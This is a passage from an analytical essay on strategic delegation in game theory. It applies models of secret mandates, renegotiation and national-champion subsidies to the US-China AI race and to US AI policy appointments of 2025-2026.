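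This also assumes that the opponent believes in the danger. In the example with uncertain spoils, suppose country 1 has good reason to fear an additional loss of 90 from a breakdown. Its leader ignores this loss, and country 2 does not believe in it. The transfers stay the same, but country 1 now loses a total of 100 in a war. A leader with a bias of 3 is worth 10q − 100(1 − q), and one with a bias of 2 is still worth 10 − 5q. Country 1 should therefore choose the riskier leader only if q is above about 96 per cent, instead of 80. If country 2 shared the fear, it would concede more to avoid a breakdown, and the riskier leader would be a safer choice.

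Few governments could be that sure of how a rival would respond, given how widely experts disagree about the danger of AI. A rival's view can also change after the appointment. If states are coming to fear a loss of control more, as Roussel and colleagues think, a rival that rejects an official's demands one year might accept them the next. But a rival that became less afraid, perhaps because its safety research had gone well, would refuse demands it had once been willing to meet, and the state would still have an official prepared to race.

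## Can the rival see the mandate, and can it be withdrawn?

Fershtman and Judd assume that each owner can read the other's contract before production starts, and that neither owner changes a contract afterwards. Most of the gains from delegation described so far depend on the same two assumptions. In AI policy, outsiders can read an official's speeches but not the private orders the official receives, and the head of government who gave those orders can usually change them.

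### Secret mandates

In the quantity example, suppose that firm 2 cannot see firm 1's contract but believes that firm 1 has an aggressive manager, and so makes only 15 units. Firm 1's most profitable reply is then 22.5 units, which a manager with a weight of 1 on profit would choose, so firm 1's owner would secretly hire that manager instead. Firm 2 can work this out, so it never believes that firm 1 has an aggressive manager. Whatever firm 2 makes, the owner's best secret contract rewards only profit, and both firms make 20 units, as they would if neither could delegate.

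Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, proved a general version of this. Secret contracts do not change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of hiring an agent, and if principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz also showed that the result can fail without these conditions.

Suppose a government praises speed in public but privately tells its AI chief to stop at the first serious warning. By Katz's reasoning, a rival should assume that the private orders are whatever would suit the government best, so the public statements should not affect what the rival does.

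*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which delegation helps even though the rival cannot observe it. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the delegate incentives or instructions, whether the parties may meet again, and how likely the rival is to find out.

The difference between incentives and instructions matters for AI because a government can change its instructions overnight without anyone abroad noticing, but it cannot change the views an official has published for ten years. Katz's result is therefore a bigger problem for appointing a loyal civil servant with bold orders than for appointing a sincere accelerationist, though the accelerationist may also have private orders.

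Suppose that, in the quantity example, only firm 1 can delegate and there is an even chance that firm 2 sees firm 1's contract before choosing its output. In equilibrium, the owner of firm 1 chooses a weight of 0.7. Firm 1 makes 24 units, firm 2 makes 18, and firm 1 earns $432. It would earn $400 if its contract were certain to stay secret and $450 if firm 2 were certain to see it. An even chance of a leak therefore preserves about two-thirds of the gain from a visible contract, as long as the leak is accurate.

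### When the appointment itself is a clue

A rival may know that a delegate is in charge without knowing the delegate's orders. Koçkesen and Ok (2002) asked what the rival should then conclude in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, a working paper published in a journal in 2004.

In their example, a proposer divides $6 by offering a responder either $1 or $5. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person would accept $1, so the proposer offers that. But the responder can pay a small fee to hire a delegate. A tough contract rewards the delegate for refusing $1 or accepting $5, and a weak contract rewards the delegate for accepting either offer. The proposer can see that the responder has hired a delegate, but not which contract the delegate has.

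The proposer does best to offer $5 if the delegate is at least 80 per cent likely to be tough, because a low offer then earns the proposer at most $1 on average. In one kind of equilibrium, the responder never hires anyone, because the proposer would assume that any delegate was weak. Koçkesen and Ok find this assumption unreasonable. A responder who wanted a weak delegate could have saved the fee and played in person, so the only good reason to hire a delegate is to get a tough one. If the proposer reasons this way, the responder hires a tough delegate and receives $5, less the costs of hiring. Koçkesen and Ok prove a similar result for a large class of games in which the players move in turn, if delegates are cheap enough.

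Their argument does not show that secret delegation helps in the quantity example, where the firms move at the same time and there is only one equilibrium. In a simultaneous game with several equilibria, a costly and visible decision to delegate may still lead to the equilibrium that the delegating side prefers. The give-way game has several equilibria because either side may be the one that races. A state in that game might therefore gain from appointing an official whose orders are secret, if the appointment itself is costly and public.

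Real appointments are harder to interpret than those in Koçkesen and Ok's model. Their delegate knows no more than the principal and does no work, so the only reason to hire one is strategic. A head of government has to put somebody in charge of AI anyway, so a rival cannot conclude from the appointment that the official has orders to race.

### Reports that are almost always right

A foreign government might learn about a mandate from a leaked memo or an intelligence source that is occasionally wrong. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that a commitment could lose all of its value even if the rival's information were 99 per cent accurate.

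The payoffs below come from Bagwell's example, as presented in Turocy (2016), *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. The labels are invented to fit this subject, and the state's payoff comes first.

| | Rival gives way | Rival stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Bold mandate | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Cautious mandate | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever the rival does, the state's payoff is 1 higher with a cautious mandate than with a bold one. But the rival prefers to give way to a bold mandate and to stand firm against a cautious one. If the rival can see the mandate perfectly, the state chooses a bold one, the rival gives way, and the state gets 5. If the rival can't see it at all, the state chooses a cautious one, the rival stands firm, and the state gets 4.

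Suppose that the rival receives a report that is wrong one time in a hundred. If the rival is certain that the mandate is bold, it will treat any report of a cautious mandate as a mistake and give way regardless. The state could then switch to a cautious mandate and get 6, so the rival's certainty would be mistaken. If the rival is certain that the mandate is cautious, it will dismiss any report of a bold one and stand firm, so the state has no reason to choose a bold mandate. The only equilibrium in which neither side randomises is therefore one where the state chooses a cautious mandate and the rival stands firm. The state gets 4, as it would if the rival could see nothing.

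van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which the players randomise. In one of these, the state chooses the bold mandate 99 per cent of the time. The rival always gives way after a report of boldness, and gives way 49 per cent of the time after a report of caution. A report of caution is now as likely to be a mistake as to be true, so the rival has no strict preference about how to respond. The state gets 4.99, almost as much as under perfect observation. van Damme and Hurkens also proposed a theory of how players settle on one equilibrium among several, and it selects this one.

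Turocy calculates that the equilibrium exists as long as the reports are right at least 75 per cent of the time. Even at 75 per cent, the state would get 4.5. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the analysis to any number of players. Except in games with special payoffs, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation survives a small amount of error.

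Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, compared the two predictions in an experiment with economics students. One student chose whether to commit, and another responded after receiving a report of that choice. When the reports were 99 per cent accurate, the number of first movers who committed rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the fifth. When they were 90 per cent accurate, it rose from 7 to 14, and in a separate ten-round session 9 out of 11 committed in each of the last three rounds. Across the sessions with unreliable reports, students who received a report of commitment ignored it in only 16 of 212 cases, and the first movers learned to rely on this.

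The errors in that experiment were random, produced by drawing numbered chips from an urn. In a real rivalry, a government benefits if its rival wrongly believes the government's mandate is bold. That false belief is worth 6 to the government in the table. The government may therefore leak false evidence, and a rival that suspects this has good reason to distrust even accurate reports of boldness.

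### The cost of finding out

A rival may also have to spend resources to observe the mandate. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, the follower must give up a small part of its payoff to see what the leader has done, and the payoffs are the same as if the leader's action were invisible. A rival that is already sure what it will find has no reason to look, and a state that knows its rival won't look has no reason to keep its commitment. As with unreliable reports, commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational.

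Morgan and Vardy (2007), in *The value of commitment in contests and tournaments when observation is costly*, find that the value of commitment also disappears in contests where the follower pays to see how much effort the leader makes, but survives in tournaments where the follower pays to see how effective that effort is. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the follower choose how accurate a signal to buy and finds an equilibrium in which commitment keeps its full value.

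For AI, this favours commitments that a rival can easily observe. A rival can read an official's speeches, but it needs spies to discover private orders, and it may decide that spying is not worth the effort if it thinks it already knows the mandate.

The mandate of the American task force on advanced AI is partly public. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026), President Trump said that the task force would approach consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force had told AI laboratories to report incidents. Any foreign government can learn this much, but it would find it much harder to learn the private instructions given to the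 task force's leader, Jay Clayton, the capabilities of the laboratories' unreleased models, or which emergency powers the president would use if a system went out of control.

### Rewriting the mandate after the rival refuses

In Koçkesen and Ok's example, suppose the proposer knows exactly how tough the delegate's mandate is but offers $1 anyway. If the delegate refuses, the responder gets nothing. The responder can do better by offering the delegate slightly more than the tough contract would pay, in return for accepting the $1. Both gain from this renegotiation, and the proposer can predict it, so the proposer offers $1 from the start. Koçkesen and Ok conclude that if renegotiation is free, and principal and delegate have the same information, delegation has no power to commit, whether or not the rival can see the contract.

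Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, explain why this problem is general. A contract with a delegate can change the rival's behaviour only if it commits the delegate to an action the principal would not want to take when the time came. If that time comes, the principal and delegate can always both benefit from dropping the plan.

Unlike a hired agent, an accelerationist official who sincerely believes that racing is safe would not agree to stop in return for a bonus, so the head of government would have to overrule or dismiss them. But the official may change their mind after an alarming test result, even if their orders stay the same. An official who cares less about the harm from a catastrophe would be a more dependable threat to the rival, but also more dangerous.

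### What could keep a mandate in place

Koçkesen and Ok note that hiring the tough delegate can still work if renegotiating the contract costs at least the $1 it would save. For a government, the equivalent deterrent might be the embarrassment of publicly overruling its own AI chief, or the loss of support from a party faction that had demanded the appointment.

A lack of information can also prevent renegotiation. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's model, the delegate can see what the rival has done but the principal cannot. When the delegate proposes new terms, the principal cannot tell whether the change would help them both or only the delegate, and may refuse. This preserves the commitment in their bargaining example, though not in one where the two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. A head of government who learned about a rival's AI programme only from the AI chief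 might likewise hesitate to intervene, and the mandate would then stay in place because the head of government did not know how close a catastrophe was.

Private information plays a similar role in Dewatripont's *Commitment through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, where a firm signs a contract with its workers to discourage a competitor from entering the market. The contract can deter entry if either the firm or its workers have private information. Otherwise, they will rewrite it once the competitor has entered, so it won't work as a deterrent.

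Gerratana and Koçkesen also describe a model by Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) in which a principal announces a contract and can then change it in secret before the agent learns something that affects the payoffs. Whether the announcement still has any value depends partly on whether the rivals' actions are strategic substitutes or complements. A government that publishes its AI chief's powers is in a similar position if it can then amend them by classified order.

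Renegotiation also takes time. Bester and Sákovics's *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* models a seller and an intermediary who can interrupt the intermediary's talks with a buyer to renegotiate the contract between them. It shows that the loss from the delay preserves part of the commitment. If an AI system could gain a decisive advantage within days, a head of government might have no time to take the decision back from the delegate, but the rival would have equally little time to notice the commitment and give way.

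A legislature could pass a law that makes the mandate harder to change, as many countries do when they give central bankers fixed terms and protect them from orders about interest rates. But a rival can wait for a fixed term to end. Laws can also contain exceptions for emergencies, and a head of government would want to use them if an AI catastrophe were approaching.

### How firmly a state should bind itself

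In the give-way game, a state gets 4 if it alone races, 2 if only its rival races and 1 if both race. Suppose the state has appointed an official who always races, and the rival races too. If the state finds out in time, it can gain 1 by overruling the official and pausing. A political penalty of more than 1 for doing so would therefore keep the mandate in place.

If a mutual race were so dangerous that it was worth −20 to each side instead of 1, overruling the official would gain the state 22. It is hard to imagine a scandal or lost election that would outweigh this. The more dangerous the race, the less believable it is that the state would let its official continue.

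The state could try to make the appointment irrevocable. The state would then get 4 if the rival gave way and −20 if the rival raced anyway. Without the official, the state could be sure of at least 2 by pausing. The irrevocable appointment is therefore worth making only if the chance that the rival will race anyway is below one in twelve. The rival might race because it had not noticed the appointment, doubted that it was irrevocable, or had already committed itself to racing.

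A less drastic mandate can be enough if the rival also fears catastrophe. A rival that races gets 4 if the state overrules its official and −20 if it does not, while a rival that pauses gets 2. The rival will pause if it sees more than a one-in-twelve chance that the official will stay in control. Schelling called this a threat that "leaves something to chance". At a 10 per cent chance, the rival would pause. If it raced by mistake, the state's expected payoff would be −0.2, rather than the −20 it would get if the official were certain to stay in control.

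A rival that does not fear the danger is much harder to deter. If its payoff from a mutual race is still 1, it will pause only if the official is more than two-thirds likely to stay in control. A state that made its mandate this durable would have an expected payoff of about −12.7 if the rival raced anyway. The state would therefore have to give up more control to deter a rival that feared a race less.

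## Accelerationist officials as delegates

Leaders often hope that the right minister will impress foreign governments, even though they can usually overrule or dismiss that minister. Robert Gates, a Republican, recalled that a main reason President Obama kept him on as defence secretary was to show foreigners that American resolve had not weakened. In *Foreign Policy Appointments*, Malis (2023) points out that such an appointment does not bind a president by itself, because a defence secretary serves under the president's direction and can be dismissed at any time. Malis therefore modelled how an official without a secure mandate could still change what a leader does, either by giving advice that the leader will want to follow or by threatening to criticise the leader in public.

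### Advice that a leader wants to follow

In the model, a foreign government decides whether to challenge a country, for example by moving into an ally's territory. The country's leader then fights or gives way. Fighting serves the national interest in only some crises. The adviser knows whether the current crisis is one of them, while the leader has only a rough idea. A hawkish adviser may recommend fighting when it is not worthwhile. The leader knows this, but still does better to follow the advice if the adviser's knowledge outweighs the bias.

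Suppose fighting is worthwhile in half of all crises, and the leader, judging alone, would be right 60 per cent of the time. With an unbiased adviser, the leader always decides correctly and fights in half of all crises. Now suppose the leader appoints someone with a two-thirds chance of being a committed hawk, who recommends fighting every time. A leader who follows this adviser fights in 83 per cent of crises and is right 67 per cent of the time, still better than judging alone. If the rival's gain from a challenge is equally likely to be anything between zero and its full loss from a fight, the chance of a challenge falls from 50 to 17 per cent.

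If the adviser were much more likely to be a committed hawk, the leader would stop believing recommendations to fight that contradicted the leader's own judgement. A leader who was right 80 per cent of the time alone would follow such a recommendation only if the adviser had at most a one-in-four chance of being a committed hawk. At that limit, the leader would fight in 62.5 per cent of crises. Malis concludes that experienced leaders have less use for biased advisers.

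Few heads of government can judge for themselves how dangerous an AI system is, so an accelerationist adviser might have a lot of influence. But the leader in Malis's model has only one adviser. A president who also hears from intelligence agencies and safety researchers can compare what they all say.

The rival in the model compares the chance of a fight if it issues a challenge with the chance if it does not. A leader who would fight either way gives the rival no reason to hold back. Similarly, the front-runner's delegate in the Subversion world was useful only if willing to pause when the laggard paused.

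### The threat to speak out

An official who disagrees with a decision can resign in protest, leak documents or refuse to defend the leader. Malis calls this the fire-alarm mechanism. It matters because voters in the model do not know what kind of leader they have. A moderate leader wants to fight only when it is worthwhile. An extreme hawk always wants to fight, and an extreme dove never does.

A leader who is an extreme dove would normally ignore an official's advice to fight. If the official protested publicly, voters, who prefer moderates, would learn that the leader is extreme. A leader who cares enough about re-election and knows that the official is ready to go public therefore fights. If 40 per cent of possible appointees would go public, an extreme dove follows advice to fight 40 per cent of the time instead of never.

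Voters believe the protest because resigning ends the official's influence, and an official has little influence to lose under a leader who ignores advice. Malis contrasts two defence secretaries. James Mattis resigned when President Trump would not reconsider pulling troops out of Syria. William Perry disagreed with President Clinton about how quickly to enlarge NATO, but stayed because Clinton had listened to his argument.

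The table compares four kinds of appointment with an unbiased, loyal official. The last column also shows a moderate leader's electoral advantage, because moderates gain when voters can recognise them.

| Leader's party and appointee | Deterrence | Quality of decisions | Voters' ability to recognise a moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove party, hawkish adviser | Better | Worse | Better |
| Dove party, independent official | Better | Better | Worse |
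| Hawk party, hawkish adviser | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hawk party, independent official | Worse | Better | Worse |

Malis proves that if a small departure from an unbiased, loyal official improves deterrence, it must also worsen the leader's decisions about when to fight, voters' ability to tell leaders apart, or both. A hawkish adviser deters a rival only by persuading the leader to fight in some crises where fighting is a mistake. An independent official makes an extreme dove behave like a moderate, so voters can no longer distinguish the two. Under a hawk-party leader, an independent official weakens deterrence, because the threat of exposure restrains the leader, who would otherwise fight too often.

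In the case of AI, an accelerationist official serving a cautious president could threaten to resign and accuse the president of letting a rival win. The threat would be more believable from someone with a well-paid career to return to, because they would have less to lose. But if the official were an investor, voters might suspect them of defending their investments.

### Evidence from defence ministries

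The model predicts that leaders of both parties will appoint hawkish advisers if they value deterrence enough, that neither will appoint dovish ones, and that dove-party leaders will choose independent officials more often. Malis compared these predictions with cabinet appointments in 51 democracies from 1966 to 2018.

Between 1947 and 2023, Democratic US presidents had a Republican defence secretary for 17 of their 36 years in office. Republican presidents held office for 40 years and never appointed a Democrat to the post.

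For the other 50 countries, Malis used party manifestos to class parties as hawkish or dovish. According to the paper's supplemental appendix, favourable mentions of the military and of special relationships with other countries counted as hawkish, and criticism of the military and calls for peace as dovish. The table shows the share of years in which leaders had each kind of defence minister.

| Defence minister | Hawk-party leaders | Dove-party leaders |
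|---|---|---|
| From the opposite camp | 14% | 26% |
| Independent | 6% | 15% |
| From the leader's own party | 64% | 48% |

Leaders were also more likely to have a defence minister from their own party when they faced re-election within two years. The share rose from 57 to 71 per cent under hawk-party leaders and from 43 to 54 per cent under dove-party leaders. Foreign ministers fitted the theory less well. Hawk-party leaders had a dovish foreign minister 16 per cent of the time, while dove-party leaders had a hawkish one 10 per cent of the time. Malis suggests that foreign ministries deal with more cooperative matters, in which deterrence matters less.

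These figures show only who was appointed. Many of the governments were coalitions, in which parties bargain over ministries, so a dove-party leader may have accepted a hawkish defence minister to win a partner's votes. The figures also do not show that hawkish ministers deterred anyone. This is hard to test because, as Malis explains, a leader who expects trouble abroad is more likely both to appoint a hawk and to face a challenge, so a simple comparison could make hawks look useless or even harmful. Malis also acknowledges that many foreign policy problems resemble a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt more than the model's deterrence game.

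### Who has run AI policy in Washington

President Trump began his second term in January 2025 by rescinding an order from President Biden that required basic safety reporting from AI companies (Arbel and Tokson 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). Within days, he issued a new order directing his science adviser, national security adviser and Special Advisor for AI and Crypto to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and write an action plan (text reproduced in Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*).

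The special adviser was David Sacks, a venture investor. According to The Information, Trump signed an order on AI and asked Sacks whether it would take the country to the forefront. Sacks agreed, adding, "We got to win." But under the January order, Sacks shared the work of reviewing and drafting policy with the heads of agencies and did not run a department.

In July 2025, the White House published its AI action plan, titled "Winning the Race". Its main goal was global dominance in AI, on the grounds that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. To achieve this, the administration proposed removing regulations, as well as references to misinformation, diversity and climate change in federal safety frameworks.

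Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had more direct power than Sacks. He ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of military systems and argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI systems not doing what people want. Hegseth would have been better placed than Sacks to carry out a threat to race, at least in military AI.

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, 15 months after Trump had set out to free AI from government constraints. The White House changed its approach because a new class of models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could find security flaws in software extraordinarily quickly.

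In June, Trump signed an order that encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, put no single AI chief in charge of releasing such models safely, but divided the work among the Treasury and the defence and homeland security departments, in consultation with several White House officials.

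Although it slowed down in some areas, the administration told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced AI faster. It did so in a presidential memorandum on national security that replaced a Biden-era document and is described in The White House In Audio's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

### The "Super Intelligence Force"

On October 4, 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton had held the intelligence post for only two months. He had previously been chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and a federal prosecutor in New York, according to his office's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (ODNI, 2026).

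Trump said the task force would keep the United States leading the world in the technology and protect the interests of all Americans. The other members included Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael. They would report to Trump and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

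The task force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's responsibilities. Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026) quoted the Wall Street Journal's view that Clayton had effectively become the administration's AI czar. Clayton told the newspaper that the president wanted the country to stay ahead and to put the American people's interests first. The title of AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) suggests another aim.

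At its first meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted a charter and commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control and accountability of AI models (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). A few days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force was concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

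Trump's own statements varied over the same months. On September 14, he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). In early November, Reuters reported that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). A foreign analyst could have used these statements to support almost any view of how far Clayton's mandate went.

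### The evidence from Beijing

China's premier, Li Qiang, announced a global action plan for governing AI on July 26, 2025, the same month as the American plan. Li called for international cooperation and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of their article that covers Li's announcement.

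Li's proposal is evidence of what China wanted other governments to hear. It does not establish which officials decide how fast Chinese laboratories move, how much those officials fear a catastrophe or what orders they have. China may have put a bold official in charge, but a premier's public call for cooperation could not reveal it. Whether China has done so remains largely an open question, whereas the evidence on the American side comes from named people and published orders.

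### The case for such officials

Supporters of the American officials usually argue that speed is right in itself. Vice President Vance warned that if the United States paused for safety work, Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, he said that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. Hegseth argued that moving slowly was the greater danger.

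Dodge and Hochberg make the most detailed case against restraint. They argue that an agreement to limit AI would bind only the United States, because American courts enforce treaties while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its laboratories ignored them. They think China would gain if everyone else slowed down, because it is behind in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them. They also doubt that inspectors could check compliance, since the same model can draft both a legal brief and a fraudulent email.

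None of these arguments supports strategic delegation, which requires the rival to slow down. Vance, Hegseth, and Dodge and Hochberg all expect China to keep going whatever the United States does, which is why they think a pause would be foolish. If they are right, the race is a pre-emption game, and even a cautious president would have reason to race without a bold official. Dodge and Hochberg come closest to a case for delegation when they write that American programmes can deter China, but they add that whether China is deterred depends on the party's own calculations.

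Arbel and Tokson reject the supporters' premise that anyone can win the race, arguing that a lead in AI does not last. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. If a leader's progress helps its rival catch up, a bold official could speed up both sides. Arbel and Tokson concede that the United States and its allies have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, which depend on manufacturing skill that is harder to copy.

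### Were the appointments strategic?

A strategic appointment requires a principal who is more cautious than the delegate. President Trump does not seem to fit that description, since he called the fear of human extinction a hoax in September 2026. Clayton began by commissioning a study of the dangers, so the delegate may have been more cautious than the president. Voters could also be the principal, as citizens are in Jackson and Morelli's model of war, but they would have had to choose a president in 2024 partly to influence China's AI programme, and it is hard to believe that many did.

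Much of the talk about racing was aimed at Americans. Senator Ted Cruz used it to argue against regulation when announcing a Senate hearing, and technology lobbyists used it to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Dodge and Hochberg complain that the action plan mentions China only twice and pays little attention to Beijing's political goals. In Paris, Vance was speaking to foreign governments, but his warning about excessive regulation seems to have been aimed at Europe at least as much as at China.

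China could draw conclusions from a speech meant for Congress, so the intended audience does not settle the matter. Malis cites archival records and press accounts which indicate that foreign governments closely study the views and influence of individual American officials. But the best evidence of a strategic motive would be something like Gates's account of why Obama kept him on, and any such account of an AI appointment may take years to appear.

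The mandate was also easy to change. In less than two years, main responsibility for AI passed from an investor who wanted to win to an intelligence chief with a four-month deadline, while the White House moved from removing rules to checking models before release. The change followed new evidence of danger, which is when a commitment to race would have had to hold. A rival that slowed down in 2025 because it believed the US government would never hesitate would have been wrong.

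Hegseth's position is an exception, because the push to use AI in the armed forces survived the change of approach and the memorandum on national security reinforced it. China would have had better reason to expect the military part of the mandate to last, although a president can also dismiss a defence secretary.

There is little sign that China gave way. Dodge and Hochberg see Li's proposal for cooperation, made soon after the United States announced that it would race, as an attempt to slow the leading country while Beijing wrote the rules, rather than as a concession. The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account called for keeping AI under human control. By then Washington was taking the dangers more seriously,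 so the talks cannot be credited to its earlier boldness. They also do not show that China slowed down.

Trade and military disputes changed over the same period, and nobody can observe what China would have done if Trump had appointed someone else. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, but that comparison ended in early 2025, too soon for the new officials to have affected it much.

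### Ideology, lobbying and elections

The simplest explanation for the 2025 appointments is that Trump agreed with the people he chose. He revoked Biden's order before the new team had written anything, and he would probably have picked similar people even if China had never learned of them. He may also have preferred optimists. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon have argued that leaders' optimism makes them receptive to advisers who predict an easy victory. This bias can lead a leader to appoint a bold adviser without any thought of deterrence.

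According to Abiri, the claim that nations must give up safety rules to win the race persists because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want simple stories. In its comments on the action plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The cut in early access from 90 days to 30 fits Abiri's explanation, and Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) described the result as easier on business.

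Lobbying explains other decisions less well. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and Anthropic withdrew them from public release, according to the part of Dodge and Hochberg's article that Claude largely wrote. An administration that did whatever AI companies wanted would probably not have sent that letter. Abiri's evidence concerns what companies said and does not establish that they chose any official.

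Elections could favour hawks even if nobody wanted to influence a rival. In *A model of conflict and leadership* (2022), Bandyopadhyay, Chattopadhyay and Oak consider a politician who divides land between citizens and insurgents. Keeping more land for citizens makes the conflict more damaging, but an able politician can limit the damage. Politicians therefore take a tough line to prove their ability, and voters reward it. Committed hawks take a tough line anyway, and voters cannot always tell whether a politician is acting from conviction or ability. As a result, hawks are more likely to win re-election under a condition that Bandyopadhyay and colleagues consider plausible.

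By the same reasoning, a politician might race towards advanced AI to look capable of handling it. The voters in this model would prefer a less hawkish policy from the same politician and end up with too much conflict. They are not choosing a hawk to frighten the insurgents. The reasoning also applies less well to AI, because the costs of racing may not be visible by the next election.

The events of autumn 2026 do not fit this model well. Trump announced the task force a month before the midterm elections and was talking about guardrails by the time of the vote. Malis's model fits better, because in it a leader from a hawkish party gains by looking moderate, although Trump could not run again and any benefit would have gone to his party. About two weeks after the vote, Trump spoke out against robust regulation, as one would expect if his softer tone had been meant for voters. But a summit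 with China came in the same month, and the change could have been meant for any of several audiences.

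## National champions as delegates

Companies build the most capable AI models, so a state that wanted someone bolder than itself to run its side of the race might rely on a company instead of an official, whom a president can dismiss. A national champion is a company that a state supports so that it can win abroad on the state's behalf. In the 1980s economists explained why a government might gain by making its champion more aggressive than the company would otherwise choose to be.

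### Paying a company to be bold

*International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (Spencer and Brander, 1983) models two firms in different countries that sell all their output abroad. One government announces a subsidy for its firm's research. Both firms then decide how much to spend on research, which lowers their costs, and then how much to produce. The subsidy leads the subsidised firm to do more research, and the foreign firm normally responds by doing less. In 1985 Brander and Spencer published a simpler model in which the government subsidises exports.

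An export subsidy can have the same effect as the manager who overlooks costs in Fershtman and Judd's model. In the earlier quantity example, if the home government pays its firm $15 a unit, the firm acts as if units cost $5 instead of $20. It makes 30 units and the foreign firm makes 15, instead of 20 each. The home firm earns $900, of which $450 comes from taxpayers, so the country gains $450 overall, up from $400 without the subsidy.

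The home firm could not have done this alone. If it announced that it would make 30 units and the foreign firm cut back, the home firm would then earn more by making fewer. The subsidy makes 30 units its most profitable choice, so the foreign firm has reason to believe the announcement.

Spencer and Brander give reasons why a government can bind itself when a firm cannot. Governments are slow to change taxes and subsidies, and they want to protect their reputation because they have many other policies to maintain. The research phase is also fairly short, so the government would not have to keep its promise for long.

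The table shows the results for this example and for the earlier example of two firms that compete on price. The home firm's profit is counted after any subsidy or tax. Each country's gain is its firm's profit minus what its taxpayers pay.

| Firms compete on | Policy | Home firm's profit | Cost to home taxpayers | Home country's gain | Foreign country's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | None | $400 | $0 | $400 | $400 |
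| Quantity | Home subsidy of $15 | $900 | $450 | $450 | $225 |
| Quantity | Both subsidise by $12 | $576 | $288 | $288 | $288 |
| Price | None | $400 | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| Price | Home subsidy of $15 | $625 | $375 | $250 | $225 |
| Price | Home tax of $15 | $225 | −$225 | $450 | $625 |

### When a subsidy is the wrong policy

*Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly* (Eaton and Grossman, 1986) showed that a subsidy is often best when firms compete on quantity, but a tax is generally best when they compete on price. In the price example, a subsidised home firm cuts its price from $40 to $30. The foreign firm responds by cutting its own price to $35, and the home country's gain falls from $400 to $250. A tax of $15 a unit works like the gentle manager. Both firms raise their prices, and the home country gains $450.

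In Eaton and Grossman's analysis, the best policy depends on the difference between how foreign firms respond and how the home firm expects them to respond. In the quantity example, each firm treats the other's output as fixed, but the foreign firm would cut half a unit for every extra unit the home firm made. The government gains by correcting this mistake. If the home firm's expectations are already right, free trade is best. By the same logic, an AI company that already allowed for its foreign rivals' reactions would need no push from its government.

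AI companies compete through research as well as prices, and the reversal is less certain for research subsidies. Spencer and Brander wrote that their results would be similar if the firms competed on price, as long as their products differed slightly. In their model, the government should subsidize research if the foreign firm does less research when the home firm does more, and tax it in the unusual case where the foreign firm does more.

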